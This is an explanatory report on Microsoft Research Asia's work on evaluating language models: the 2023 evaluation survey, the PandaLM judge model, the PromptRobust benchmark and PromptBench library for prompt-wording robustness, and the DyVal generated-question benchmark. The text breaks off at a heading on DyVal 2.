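# Microsoft Research Asia's work on evaluating language models: the 2023 survey, PromptBench and DyVal

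## What evaluating a language model involves, and how the 2023 survey organised it

Large language models (LLMs) are programs, trained on large amounts of text, that answer or continue written input. Evaluating one means giving it tasks and scoring the results, so that people can compare models, find their faults and decide where to use them. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made evaluation harder because one program now handled translation, medical questions and school exams, while most existing tests covered a single task.

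From early 2023, a group led by Xing Xie and Jindong Wang at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing worked with students and university partners on evaluating language models. The group's list of this work, *Papers*, runs from a study of how ChatGPT handles unexpected inputs to DyVal 2, a method for rewriting test questions, added in January 2024. It also includes PandaLM, a model that judges other models' answers, and PromptBench, a test of sensitivity to wording, both from June 2023. *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the group's overview of the field, followed in July. It has sixteen authors at eight institutions. The two first authors, Yupeng Chang and Xu Wang, were at Jilin University in Changchun.

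Xie joined the lab in 2001 and is now one of its Assistant Managing Directors, according to his Microsoft Research staff profile, *Xing Xie*. Jindong Wang was a Senior Researcher there from 2019 to 2024 and moved to William & Mary, a university in Virginia, in January 2025, as he writes in *Prof Jindong Wang is recruiting fully funded PhD students Fall 2026*. He is an Assistant Professor of Data Science, according to the university's page *Jindong Wang*.

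### One question and three ways to score it

An evaluator might give a model the film review "The plot drags, but I left the cinema smiling" with the instruction "Is this review positive or negative?" The instruction is the prompt and the review is the sample. The prompt usually stays the same throughout a test while the samples change. A few thousand such reviews, each with an agreed answer, make a benchmark when combined with a scoring rule. A benchmark is static if its questions are fixed.

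The cheapest way to score an answer is to have a program compare it with the expected one. Under exact match, if the expected answer is "positive", that output scores 1 and any other scores 0, even "This is a positive review", which any reader would accept. Evaluators therefore write small scripts to extract the label from a wordy reply, but the scripts make mistakes. Laskar, Alqahtani and colleagues (2024) report in *A Systematic Survey and Critical Review on Evaluating Large Language Models* that relying on these scripts alone can shift results by more than 10% in many tasks.

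Plain accuracy can also mislead. If only ten reviews in a hundred are negative, a model that always answers "positive" is right 90% of the time and finds none of the negative ones. The F1 score guards against this by combining precision (the share of reviews labelled negative that really are) with recall (the share of negative reviews the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

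For negative reviews, the lazy model's F1 is zero. Besides accuracy measures like this, Chang and colleagues list three families of automatic metric. Calibration metrics compare a model's confidence with its results. If a model labels a set of reviews with 80% confidence, about 80% of those labels should be right. Fairness metrics compare how a model treats different groups, for instance whether it labels reviews by women and by men "positive" equally often. Robustness metrics measure how much a model's performance drops when the input is unusual or designed to mislead it.

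People can score answers that have no single correct form, such as a summary of the review. Chang and colleagues advise evaluators to decide how many raters they need, what expertise the raters should have and what criteria to use. They also warn that ratings vary with culture and individual taste. Human scoring is slow and expensive, so researchers began using other models to score answers.

In *PandaLM*, for example, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to read an instruction and two answers, then produce a verdict (first, second or tie), a reason and a reference answer. The project was led from Peking and Westlake universities, and Jindong Wang and Xie were among the co-authors. For training data, the team had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 compare pairs of answers from five small open models. GPT-3.5 tended to favour an answer for its position, so they discarded every comparison whose verdict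 changed when the answers were swapped, which left 300,000 examples. In use, PandaLM also judges each pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie.

To check the judge, three hired annotators labelled a separate set of comparisons. GPT-4 matched the human label in 66.5% of cases, the small PandaLM (7 billion parameters) in 59.3% and the large one (70 billion) in 66.9%. The large version's lead over GPT-4 is about four comparisons out of 999, though its F1 lead is wider, at 0.69 against 0.62. Training on reasons seems to matter a good deal, since a small version trained on verdicts alone scored 47.25%, the same as always choosing the second answer. The test comparisons are also the clearer cases, because Wang and colleagues dropped those on which the annotators strongly disagreed and kept about 1,000 of 2,500.

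A judge that errs on a third of single comparisons can still rank whole models sensibly. Human annotators preferred LLaMA-7B's answers to Bloom-7B's by 72 to 28, with 11 ties. The small version of PandaLM ranked the two models in the same order, but with a narrower margin and more ties (46 to 29, with 36 ties). Wang and colleagues then used it as intended, to choose training settings for the five models. On 170 instructions, human raters preferred the models trained with PandaLM's settings in about 80 cases on average, and those trained with the standard settings in about 25. This is good evidence that PandaLM can choose training settings, but the evidence for it as a general judge is weaker, because the tests on legal and biomedical questions treated GPT-4's verdicts as correct and so mostly measured agreement between two models.

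None of these scoring methods helps if the model's training data contains the test questions or close copies of them, a problem called data contamination. Developers train models on text from the internet, where most benchmarks are also published. If the cinema review and its label were in the training data, the model could answer correctly from memory and score the same as if it had worked out the answer. Laskar and colleagues note that most earlier zero-shot evaluations, in which the prompt contains no worked examples, did not check for contamination. Answers can also leak through the prompt. Chang and colleagues recount researchers' claim that GPT-3.5 could solve MIT's mathematics and engineering exams and that GPT-4 did even better. The researchers had accidentally included the correct answers in the prompts.

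### What, where and how

Chang and colleagues sort the field by what to evaluate, where to evaluate it (on which datasets and benchmarks) and how to evaluate it. For the film review, the task is sentiment analysis, the samples come from a collection such as GLUE, and a program scores the answers. The survey divides what to evaluate into seven areas, and the findings within each area vary widely in kind.

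| Area | One finding reported in the survey |
|---|---|
| Natural language processing | GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard classed highly nonsensical phrases as meaningful |
| Robustness, ethics, bias and trustworthiness | ChatGPT's toxic output rose up to sixfold when researchers gave it a role to play |
| Social science | Accuracy stayed below 40% on recognising implicit hate and empathy |
| Natural science and engineering | ChatGPT solved 83% of the simplest questions in a mathematics test and 10% of the most complex |
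| Medicine | On surgical knowledge, GPT-3.5 scored 46.8% and GPT-4 76.4% |
| Agents (models that use tools) | Toolformer learned through training when to call outside software |
| Other uses, including education, search and personality tests | GPT-4 scored 117 for emotional intelligence, above 89% of human participants |

On where to evaluate, the survey has a table of 46 benchmarks of three kinds. General benchmarks span many tasks. BIG-bench, for example, has 204 tasks from 450 contributors. Specific benchmarks test one application, as API-Bank does with 264 dialogues in which the model must call software tools correctly. Multimodal benchmarks add images or video, and SEED-Bench has 19,000 multiple-choice questions about both. These categories are loosely defined, and M3KE, a test of knowledge from the Chinese education system, is listed as specific in the table but described as general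 in the text.

Under "how", Chang and colleagues divide evaluation methods into automatic and human, according to whether a program can compute the criterion. PandaLM, a judge model, therefore counts as automatic. Chatbot Arena is also classed as automatic, which is odd because its users vote for the better of two anonymous models. Laskar and colleagues treat judging by a model as a separate method, which seems better because judge models have biases that a string comparison lacks. For example, some favour answers from their own model family.

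Chang and colleagues also describe newer protocols that change the source of test questions. In AdaTest, a person picks the good tests from a pool of candidates and sorts them by topic. DynaBench has crowd workers write hard samples, such as sarcastic reviews for sentiment analysis. CheckList generates many items by filling in templates such as "The film was not [adjective]".

### The scorecard of 2023

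The survey ends its review of results by listing the models' strengths and weaknesses. The strengths are fluent writing, sentiment analysis and text classification, arithmetic and logical reasoning, translation and question answering. The weaknesses include difficulty with abstract reasoning, languages with non-Latin scripts or little training text, up-to-date information and visual input, as well as invented facts, social bias and sensitivity to the wording of prompts.

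Some entries are stated more firmly than the evidence supports. The praise for arithmetic rests on a study in which ChatGPT beat GPT-3.5 on most tasks, which doesn't show that either model met a fixed standard of competence. The body of the survey reports that models have trouble with logical reasoning on unfamiliar data, but the list omits this. Chang and colleagues expected the lists to become outdated and told readers to run their own tests on current systems.

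Abstract reasoning has changed most. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it in May 2025, as Chollet and colleagues found in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to an ARC Prize result quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The survey's remark that models could not engage in mathematical research is also obsolete. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

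Two of the old weaknesses persist in milder form. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

### An agenda the group partly wrote for itself

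Chang and colleagues close with seven "grand challenges" and call for evaluation to become a discipline in its own right. They want benchmarks for artificial general intelligence that draw on education, psychology and the social sciences, and behavioural tests in open settings, for example with a model controlling a robot. They call for more varied and efficient tests of robustness. Because models can memorise static public benchmarks, they ask for "dynamic and evolving" evaluation. They also want "principled and trustworthy" evaluation, which means scrutinising the test as well as the model, for example by asking how anyone can know that a freshly generated question is new to the model. The sixth challenge is to build unified systems that serve every kind of LLM task, from safety to fine-tuning, and the last is to use test results to improve models.

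The group was already working on several of these. PromptBench, which came out a month before the survey, tests robustness. DyVal provided the kind of dynamic test the survey called for by generating questions from graphs. The Meta Semantic Template of October 2023 did so by having a second model rephrase existing sentences and then swapping words at random. The group did less on principled evaluation. DyVal 2 draws on psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities with tests, but more to establish what a question measures than whether it is new. The group's unified evaluation was also narrower than the survey proposed. PromptBench became a library that combines prompts, datasets, attacks and dynamic tests in one codebase, which is useful to researchers but much less than a system for value alignment, safety and verification. The survey gives PandaLM as its example of unified evaluation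 and PromptBench as its first example of turning results into improvements, so its agenda also describes work already under way.

### Reception, and the limits of a catalogue

The journal version of Chang and colleagues' survey appeared in *ACM Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology* in June 2024. Two years later it had about 1,000 citations, according to Rankless' *Jindong Wang*, a profile in an index built on the scholarly database OpenAlex. The survey's companion reading list on GitHub was last updated in April 2026, according to Good First Issue's *MLGroupJLU/LLM-eval-survey*.

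Citations of a survey mostly show that people found it a useful overview, and other surveys organised the field differently. *Evaluating Large Language Models* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, Tianjin University, October 2023) divides it into knowledge and capability, alignment (whether a model's behaviour fits human values) and safety, and explicitly contrasts this with a structure built on tasks, datasets and methods. The survey from Jilin and Microsoft (Chang and colleagues) puts factual accuracy among language tasks, next to translation, whereas Guo and colleagues put truthfulness under alignment. They also place robustness under safety, alongside tests for power-seeking behaviour. Their scheme is more useful for deciding whether to deploy a model, while the Jilin and Microsoft survey is easier to use for looking up a benchmark. *Toward Generalizable Evaluation in the LLM Era* (2025) describes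 a later, general move from task-specific to capability-based evaluation.

Laskar and colleagues argue that both 2023 surveys cover benchmark tasks, datasets and criteria but neglect whether anyone can reproduce the results. Their criticism needs qualifying on robustness, because Chang and colleagues give it a section, although that section concerns the stability of models, not of evaluations. The criticism holds on reproducibility. Laskar and colleagues cite an analysis of 212 evaluation papers, which found that 53% of the papers made their code available, 29% gave the model version, and 79% of the comparisons between models were unfair.

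A catalogue inherits these defects because its compilers do not rerun the experiments. Chang and colleagues write that there is no evidence that any one protocol or benchmark is the most useful. Reading more papers would not have supplied that evidence. Compilers also cannot tell whether two results differ because of the models or because of the set-up. Laskar and colleagues give an example from SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations to summarise. Adding a word limit to the prompt lowered the scores in one study and raised them in another.

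## Whether a model's score survives a change of wording: PromptRobust and the PromptBench library

Prompt robustness is how far a model keeps its score when the wording of an instruction changes but its meaning does not. A change in score after a typo or a synonym is more troubling than one after an added word limit, because a word limit changes what the prompt asks for. The group released its benchmark for prompt robustness in June 2023 and described it in *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The paper's first author, Kaijie Zhu, was an intern at Microsoft Research Asia from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The benchmark was first called PromptBench, a name the group later gave to a software library.

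### Altered samples and altered prompts

The group began by testing ChatGPT on altered samples. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, February 2023) mainly used AdvGLUE, a version of the GLUE language tasks with typos, distracting sentences and hand-written traps added to the samples. It also used ANLI, a set of difficult inference questions, along with product reviews and medical cases that were released in 2022 and so were unlikely to have been in ChatGPT's training data. ChatGPT did better than nine other models on every adversarial classification task. It still failed on 39.9% of the altered film reviews, where guessing would fail on 50%, and on 55.3% of ANLI, where guessing would fail on about 67%. The test sets were small (148 film reviews, for example) because OpenAI did not yet offer a way to query ChatGPT by program.

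PromptRobust alters the instruction rather than the samples. An altered sample can spoil only one answer, but the same prompt goes in front of every sample, so one bad prompt can spoil 872 answers on SST-2, the film review dataset. A company that writes a prompt once and runs it on every customer's message faces the same risk.

PromptRobust's altered prompts give the model the same harmless task as the originals, and a failure is a wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues call them adversarial prompts because the search methods come from research on attacking models. They differ from jailbreaks, which are worded to get output that the developer has forbidden, and from prompt injection, which plants instructions that make a model do something unauthorised, such as leaking data.

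### How the search works

Let P be the prompt, x a sample, y its correct answer, D the dataset and f the model. The search looks for an alteration δ, from a permitted set C, that solves

max over δ in C of Σ L( f([P + δ, x]), y ), summed over all (x, y) in D

Here [P + δ, x] is the altered prompt followed by the sample, and the loss L grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct one. The search picks the permitted alteration that increases the loss most across the whole dataset.

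The methods need only the model's outputs, so they work on closed models such as ChatGPT. A typical word-level method deletes each word in turn to see how much the result worsens, then tries replacements for the words that matter most. Producing one adversarial prompt took about 100 passes through the dataset on average. The set C is meant to preserve meaning. For instance, TextFooler may swap a word only if a separate program rates the similarity of the old and new sentences at 0.84 or higher, where 1 means identical. DeepWordBug may make up to 30 single-character edits, which is a lot for a one-sentence prompt.

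Zhu and colleagues adapted seven methods for altering prompts at four levels. They illustrate the methods on the prompt "As a mathematics instructor, calculate the answer to the following problem related to", followed by a topic.

| Level | Method | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | TextBugger | Adds typos | "instructor" becomes "instructorr" |
| Character | DeepWordBug | Changes letters | "answer" becomes "answex" |
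| Word | TextFooler | Substitutes near-synonyms | "instructor" becomes "prof" and "answer" becomes "address" |
| Word | BertAttack | Substitutes words that fit the context | "answer" becomes "sum" |
| Sentence | CheckList | Adds a random string | "KjPJJ2a7RB" |
| Sentence | StressTest | Adds an irrelevant truism | "and false is not true" |
| Semantic | Translation | Rephrases the whole prompt | "Compute the result of" |

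For the semantic level, GPT-4 generated ten versions of each prompt in each of six languages, including Chinese, Arabic and French, and Google Translate turned them back into English.

### The size of the drop

Tasks have different metrics and models start from different scores, so Zhu and colleagues report the share of the original score that a model loses. They call this the Performance Drop Rate:

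PDR = 1 − (score with the altered prompt / score with the original prompt)

If a model's score falls from 90% to 60%, the PDR is 1 − 60/90, or 0.33. The PDR is negative if the altered prompt improves the score. Because the measure is relative, a weak model can look fragile after a small drop. For example, a fall from 20% to 10% gives a PDR of 0.5.

The benchmark covers eight tasks, including sentiment analysis, translation and mathematics, across 13 datasets. Each prompt either describes the task or gives the model a role ("as a sentiment classifier"), and includes either three worked examples (few-shot) or none (zero-shot), which makes four types. Zhu and colleagues wrote ten prompts of each type per dataset and attacked the best three. They considered nine models but dropped Dolly, Cerebras-GPT and GPT-NeoX, which did badly even with unaltered prompts.

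That left six models, but running the search on GPT-4 was too expensive. For each of the other five, 12 prompts and seven methods gave 84 adversarial prompts per dataset, or 5,460 across all five models. Vicuna and Llama 2 both produced meaningless output on four datasets, and excluding those cases removes 672 prompts, which gives the published total of 4,788.

| Model | Average PDR | Standard deviation | Accuracy on QNLI with unaltered prompts |
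|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 0.69 | 0.34 | 28% |
| Llama 2-13B-chat | 0.51 | 0.39 | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 0.18 | 0.26 | 78% |
| Flan-T5-large | 0.13 | 0.19 | 85% |
| Flan-UL2 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 0.08 | 0.21 | not listed |

Word-level changes did the most harm, with an average performance drop rate (PDR) of 0.33 for BertAttack and 0.31 for TextFooler. Zhu and colleagues put the word-level drop at 39% in their introduction, but their results support about 33%. The average PDR was 0.22 for rephrasing by translation, about 0.2 for typos and just over 0.1 for added sentences. Worked examples helped, as few-shot prompts had an average PDR of 0.21, compared with about 0.33 for zero-shot prompts. Size mattered less than one might expect, since Flan-T5-large, with 0.8 billion parameters, held up better than ChatGPT.

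The standard deviations are larger than these averages for all seven methods and for every model except Vicuna and Llama 2. Some altered prompts ruined the score, others had no effect and a few improved it. ChatGPT's average PDR of 0.18 is therefore a poor predictor of any particular typo's effect.

To see why the prompts fail, Zhu and colleagues estimated how much each word of the input influenced the result. They measured how strongly the loss responds to small changes in a word's internal representation, then rescaled the values from 0 to 1. With an intact prompt, the word "lazy" in a review carried most of the weight and the model correctly answered "negative". When DeepWordBug changed "Determine" to "Qetermine", the weight moved from "awful" in the review to the misspelt word, and the model answered wrongly. This explanation is plausible but rests on selected examples. Zhu and colleagues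 also use the technique to explain why adding "and true is true" sometimes helps, by drawing weight towards the right label, so the explanation fits both outcomes and cannot predict which one will occur.

Adversarial prompts also transferred poorly between models. ChatGPT's performance dropped by 0.34 with BertAttack prompts made against ChatGPT itself, but by 0.18 with those made against Flan-T5-large. The prompts made against ChatGPT lowered Flan-T5-large's performance by only 0.05.

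### Does the evidence show fragile models?

The weak transfer undermines the comparison between GPT-4 and the other five models. GPT-4 was tested only on prompts crafted against ChatGPT, while each of the others was tested on prompts crafted against that model. GPT-4's 0.08 is therefore more comparable to a transfer result than to ChatGPT's 0.18, and a search aimed at GPT-4 might have found prompts that lowered its score much more. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that weak transfer may explain GPT-4's apparent robustness.

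It is also unclear how many of the altered prompts kept their meaning. "Calculate the address" does not mean the same as "calculate the answer", and "calculate the sum" is the wrong instruction if the problem is a subtraction. Five volunteers compared 100 altered prompts, excluding sentence-level ones, with their originals, and Zhu and colleagues report that at least 85% were acceptable. They describe this figure in one place as a share of people and in another as a share of prompts, but with only five raters it is probably an average over judgements. Either way, up to about one in seven may have changed the meaning. In one rejected prompt, "choose between" positive and negative had become "pause between". When Zhu and colleagues recalculated the results without the rejected prompts, the word-level drops changed only slightly, to 0.29 and 0.31, so changes in meaning do not explain most of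 the effect.

PromptRobust's defence of the search itself is less convincing. The stated aim is to simulate users' mistakes, and each typo does look ordinary on its own. But users mistype more or less at random, while the search tries many alterations and keeps the most harmful. The benchmark therefore shows how much harm an ordinary-looking mistake can do, but not how often such mistakes matter. The translated prompts are closest to what a person might write, and even those reduced performance by 0.22 on average.

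The scoring is a further problem. QNLI is a two-way question (does this passage contain the answer?), so guessing would score about 50%. On the unaltered prompts, Vicuna scored 28% and Llama 2 scored 15%. Scores that far below chance suggest that the scoring program did not recognise the form of many replies. If so, much of the PDR for these two models, the highest in the study, would reflect how reliably they produced the expected label.

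GPT-4 shows the same pattern in a side experiment that combined altered prompts with AdvGLUE's altered samples. It classified 63.5% of the film reviews correctly with the original prompts and 0% with BertAttack's prompts. A model guessing at random between the two labels would be right about half the time, so a model that scores zero must either be swapping the labels consistently or answering in the wrong form. As an example of the wrong form, Zhu and colleagues quote a model that replied "None of the above choices" when asked for a positive or negative verdict.

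### Rigid scoring as part of the cause

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Flaw or Artifact?* They ran seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks, with 12 paraphrased prompt templates for each, and scored the results in two ways. The traditional method used a fixed rule, which for multiple-choice questions meant checking which option the model rated most probable, regardless of what it would have written. In the other method, Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether the written answer meant the same as the correct one.

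On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 under the fixed rule ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was about half a point. The judge also made rankings more consistent. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means that two templates put the models in the same order. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave almost the same results. A judge is not always necessary, however. On mathematics problems, where the rule could recognise equivalent expressions, both methods gave a correlation of 0.96.

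Much of the sensitivity reported for multiple-choice tests therefore came from the scoring, but wording still had an effect. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues also had people check one model's answers to 50 questions. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. On GPQA Diamond the figure was 52%.

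A model's average score can stay about the same while its individual answers change, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge hardly moved, yet the outcome changed with the template on 14% of the questions that people checked. The stable average is more reassuring to someone ranking models than to someone who needs one answer. Hua and colleagues call these changes minimal, which seems to understate them.

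Their experiment doesn't refute PromptRobust, because they used 12 reasonable paraphrases and did not search for ones that would lower the score. Other researchers still treated the problem as real. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (February 2025) introduced a dataset for predicting which small rewordings will make a model fail, and reported that models can write variants of a prompt but cannot predict which will work best.

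### Consistency in the models of 2026

The most recent evidence is from *Humanity's First Exam*, where Kelly and colleagues found that even the best models do worse when they have to be right every time than on a single try. Each family of four questions consists of a seed question and three close variants, and the strictest score requires a model to be right on repeated runs and across the family. The five best models scored between 80.5% and 92.4% on this measure. All five could answer every family's questions at least once in four tries, so their failures reflect inconsistency rather than missing ability. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

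This exam tests reliability in general, and wording is only one part of it. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the variants may change the objects or the layout as well as the words. Kelly and colleagues kept only seed questions that at least one of five recent models had got wrong, and most of the errors were in reading images. Some of the fall in scores is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent questions right in a row only 89% of the time. The exam shows that strong models still make mistakes on near-identical questions, but it doesn't measure how much a typo in the instruction would lower their scores. Measuring that would take a search like PromptRobust's on current models, with answers scored by meaning.

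### Measuring the whole range of prompts

A practical response to prompt sensitivity is to test many prompts and report the spread. The obstacle is cost, since 100 templates on 1,000 questions need 100,000 answers. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), a team from the University of Michigan, MIT, IBM and elsewhere, offer a cheaper way in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*. Their method, PromptEval, estimates the chance that template i leads to a correct answer on question j as

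P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

where θᵢ stands for how well the template works and βⱼ for how hard the question is. If the two are equal the chance is 50%, and if θᵢ is higher by 2 it is 88%. The formula comes from item response theory, which psychometricians use to estimate a person's ability from exam answers. Here the template takes the place of the person.

PromptEval collects answers for a small, balanced sample of template and question pairs. It fits the two sets of values to those answers, fills in the missing pairs with predicted chances of a correct answer, and averages over the questions to get a score for each template. The median score represents typical performance, the 5th percentile what an unskilled user might get, and the 95th percentile what an expert prompt writer might achieve. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Polo and colleagues accurately estimated these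 figures for 100 templates using only as many model answers as it takes to run two templates on every question.

This fits ordinary use better than PromptRobust's worst cases, provided the pool of templates resembles what people write. But PromptEval's formula has no term for a template that suits some questions and not others, though this matters less for averages than for single answers. It also assumes each right-or-wrong mark is correct, so a rigid scoring rule would distort its estimates just as it distorts a single score.

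### The PromptBench library

The group put its robustness work into PromptBench, a Python library first released in December 2023 and described by Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. To run an evaluation, the user loads a dataset and a model, writes the prompts, and specifies how to process and score the output. The library also includes the seven PromptRobust methods, prompting techniques such as asking a model to reason step by step, tools for analysing results, and DyVal's generated questions. According to the update log reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the library added support for image models in March 2024, and PromptEval and DyVal 2 in August 2024.

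Other developers adopted parts of PromptBench. *Prompt Attack*, a user guide for the OpenCompass evaluation platform, explains how to install the library and run its attacks on the platform's own datasets.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues promised that the code would be "continuously supported", but that support has ended. The repository was still active in May 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. Microsoft now lists it as archived and read-only, with a last update in February 2026. Anyone can still copy and extend the code, but the update log includes no model newer than GPT-4o, so researchers who want to test a current system will probably have to add it themselves.

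## Whether freshly generated questions solve the problem of memorised tests: DyVal and DyVal 2

PromptRobust changes the instruction but keeps the benchmark's questions, so it cannot correct a score that depends on memorised answers. To address memorisation, the group used dynamic evaluation, in which a program generates or transforms the questions at test time. *DyVal* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to reasoning problems.

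Fixed public questions leak into training data. This is well documented, and Zhu and colleagues point out that the developers of GPT-4 and Llama acknowledge it. The argument for dynamic evaluation is that newly generated questions cannot have been in the training data, so a good score on them must show ability. The questions will be new only if the generator has so many possible outputs that repeats are rare. The conclusion about ability is the weakest step, because a new question can come in a familiar form, and a model can fail it for reasons unrelated to reasoning.

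*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews other ways to deal with leaked questions. One approach is to look for test questions in the training text, or for signs of memorisation, such as a model doing better on an original question than on a paraphrase. But companies rarely release their training data, and detecting contamination can only cast doubt on a score, not correct it. Another approach is to renew the questions by hand. DynaBench relies on crowd workers, and LiveBench collects recent material, such as competition problems, every few months. This takes constant human effort, and competitions sometimes reuse old problems.

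### How DyVal builds a question

DyVal uses a generator to build a problem at random, constraints to keep it valid and set its difficulty, and a description function to put it into English. Each problem is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a set of points, or nodes, joined by one-way links that never form a loop. In arithmetic the graph is a tree. Its bottom nodes, called leaves, hold numbers from 1 to 10, and every other node applies an operation to the nodes below it. The top node, the root, holds the answer.

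Suppose the constraints ask for three levels, with two branches below each node. The generator might pick the leaves 3, 5, 2 and 7, add the first pair (3 + 5 = 8), multiply the second (2 × 7 = 14) and add the results (8 + 14 = 22). The description function then gives the nodes meaningless names and describes them one at a time, roughly like this:

> The value of aaa is 3. The value of aab is 5. aac gets its value by adding together the values of aaa and aab. The value of aad is 2. The value of aae is 7. aaf gets its value by multiplying together the values of aad and aae. aag gets its value by adding together the values of aac and aaf. Compute the result of aag.

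The program works out the answer as it builds the tree, so nobody has to write an answer key. The prompt includes an instruction to put the answer between triple angle brackets. An arithmetic answer must be within 0.01% of the true value to count as correct.

Zhu and colleagues built seven tasks this way. Arithmetic and the three logic tasks use trees, and so do most of the linear equations. The two path-finding tasks use general graphs, in which a node can link to several others without a strict hierarchy. An evaluator can make a tree deeper or wider, give a graph more nodes and links, add extra random links, or insert irrelevant descriptions. The evaluator can also order the sentences with the leaves first, with the root first, or at random.

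### The chance of a repeated question

Zhu and colleagues support the claim of novelty with a theorem. Take a tree with d levels and w branches below each node, k possible operations and n possible leaf values. The probability that two independently generated trees are identical is

P = 1 / (k^a × n^b), where a = (w^(d−1) − 1) / (w − 1) and b = w^(d−1)

Here a is the number of nodes that hold operations and b is the number of leaves. The proof multiplies the chances of a match at every node. With six possible operations and ten possible values, a tree with four levels and two branches per node has seven operation nodes and eight leaves, so P = 1 / (6⁷ × 10⁸), or about 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁴. Zhu and colleagues give about 10⁻¹⁵, but the error doesn't affect their point.

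Small trees allow far fewer questions. The easiest level in the experiments has depth 2 and width 2. The appendix describes a problem of depth 2 as a calculation with two variables, so the experiments count depth as the theorem does. Such a tree has one operation and two leaves, which allows 6 × 10² = 600 questions. If a program draws 500 questions at random from these 600, only about 340 will be distinct. True-or-false logic, with three operations and two values, allows 12 questions at this level and about 560,000 at the hardest. The real totals are lower, because operations such as square root and NOT take one input instead of two.

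The guarantee of novelty is therefore strong for the harder arithmetic problems but almost useless for the easiest logic problems. It also rules out only exact repeats. A tree with one leaf changed from 3 to 4 counts as new, even if the model has been trained on thousands of similar trees.

### Scores from D1 to D4

Zhu and colleagues tested eight models at four levels of difficulty, D1 to D4. The trees grew from depth 2 to depth 4 and the general graphs from 7 nodes to 20. Each dataset had 500 questions, and the team ran each test three times. The table gives average accuracy over the three sentence orders for the June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

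| Task | What the model must find | GPT-4, D1 to D4 | GPT-3.5, D1 to D4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | The value of the root | 99% to 79% | 97% to 72% |
| Linear equations | x and y, after working out a coefficient | 57% to 37% | 36% to 17% |
| Boolean logic | Whether the root is true or false | 100% to 99% | 99% to 95% |
| Deductive logic | What the premises imply about the conclusion | 94% to 90% | 82% to 57% |
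| Abductive logic | What the conclusion implies about a premise | 89% to 58% (D3) | 42% to 58% (D3) |
| Reachability | Whether a path links two nodes | 87% to 71% | 62% to 54% |
| Maximum-sum path | The path with the largest total | 32% to 13% | 28% to 6% |

Most scores fell as the problems grew, and the gap between the two models often widened. In separate tests on GPT-3.5, making the trees deeper lowered scores more than any other change to them, which suggests that the model struggled with long chains of steps.

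Zhu and colleagues read 20 of GPT-4's failures from each of four tasks. Some were calculation errors, such as 20/7 = 37.28. In others, GPT-4 misapplied a rule, contradicted itself, answered without showing any working, or set up the calculation correctly but never finished it. In one of these unfinished cases the answer was about 11.8 billion, so the problem tested long arithmetic as much as reasoning.

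In all three printed abductive logic examples, GPT-4's final answer matches the answer key, so an accuracy test would have marked it correct. In one of them, the key lists the value as impossible to determine, but under DyVal's own rules it must be false. These may be errors in preparing the appendix, but they show that an answer key generated by a program needs checking too.

The team also gave D4 problems in mathematics and logic to 82 people with at least a bachelor's degree, who each answered five questions per task. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 beat the human average on most of the tasks, though GPT-4 struggled with linear equations and abductive logic. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these problems are harder for people than for models. Following a dozen nodes with names like "aaf" takes patience as well as reasoning, so the models' higher scores are weak evidence that they reasoned better.

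### What a low score can mean

Four models (Flan-T5-large, phi-1.5, WizardMath-13B and Xwin-13B) scored zero or almost zero on every task. Three of them had excellent results on existing benchmarks, and Zhu and colleagues see the contrast as a sign of possible contamination or poor training data. But the zeros include true-or-false questions, on which guessing would score about 50%. The likelier explanation, as with PromptRobust's lowest scores, is answer format, since these models probably did not put their answers in the required brackets.

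Other scores also depend more on how a model responds than on how well it reasons. When Zhu and colleagues balanced the reachability questions so that half the answers were "true", GPT-3.5 answered "true" every time and scored exactly 50%. Its fall from 62% to 54% in the main experiment may therefore mostly reflect the share of true answers in each set. Three worked examples in the prompt raised its D4 score on this task from 49% to 82%. Sentence order also mattered. GPT-4 scored 63% on D4 reachability when each node was described after the nodes it leads to, and 77% when the order was reversed.

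A low score on DyVal also cannot show that a model did well on other tests by memorising them. To identify contamination, an evaluator has to compare the model's results on old and new versions of the same questions, and DyVal's questions have no older, public versions.

### DyVal 2 and the rewriting of old questions

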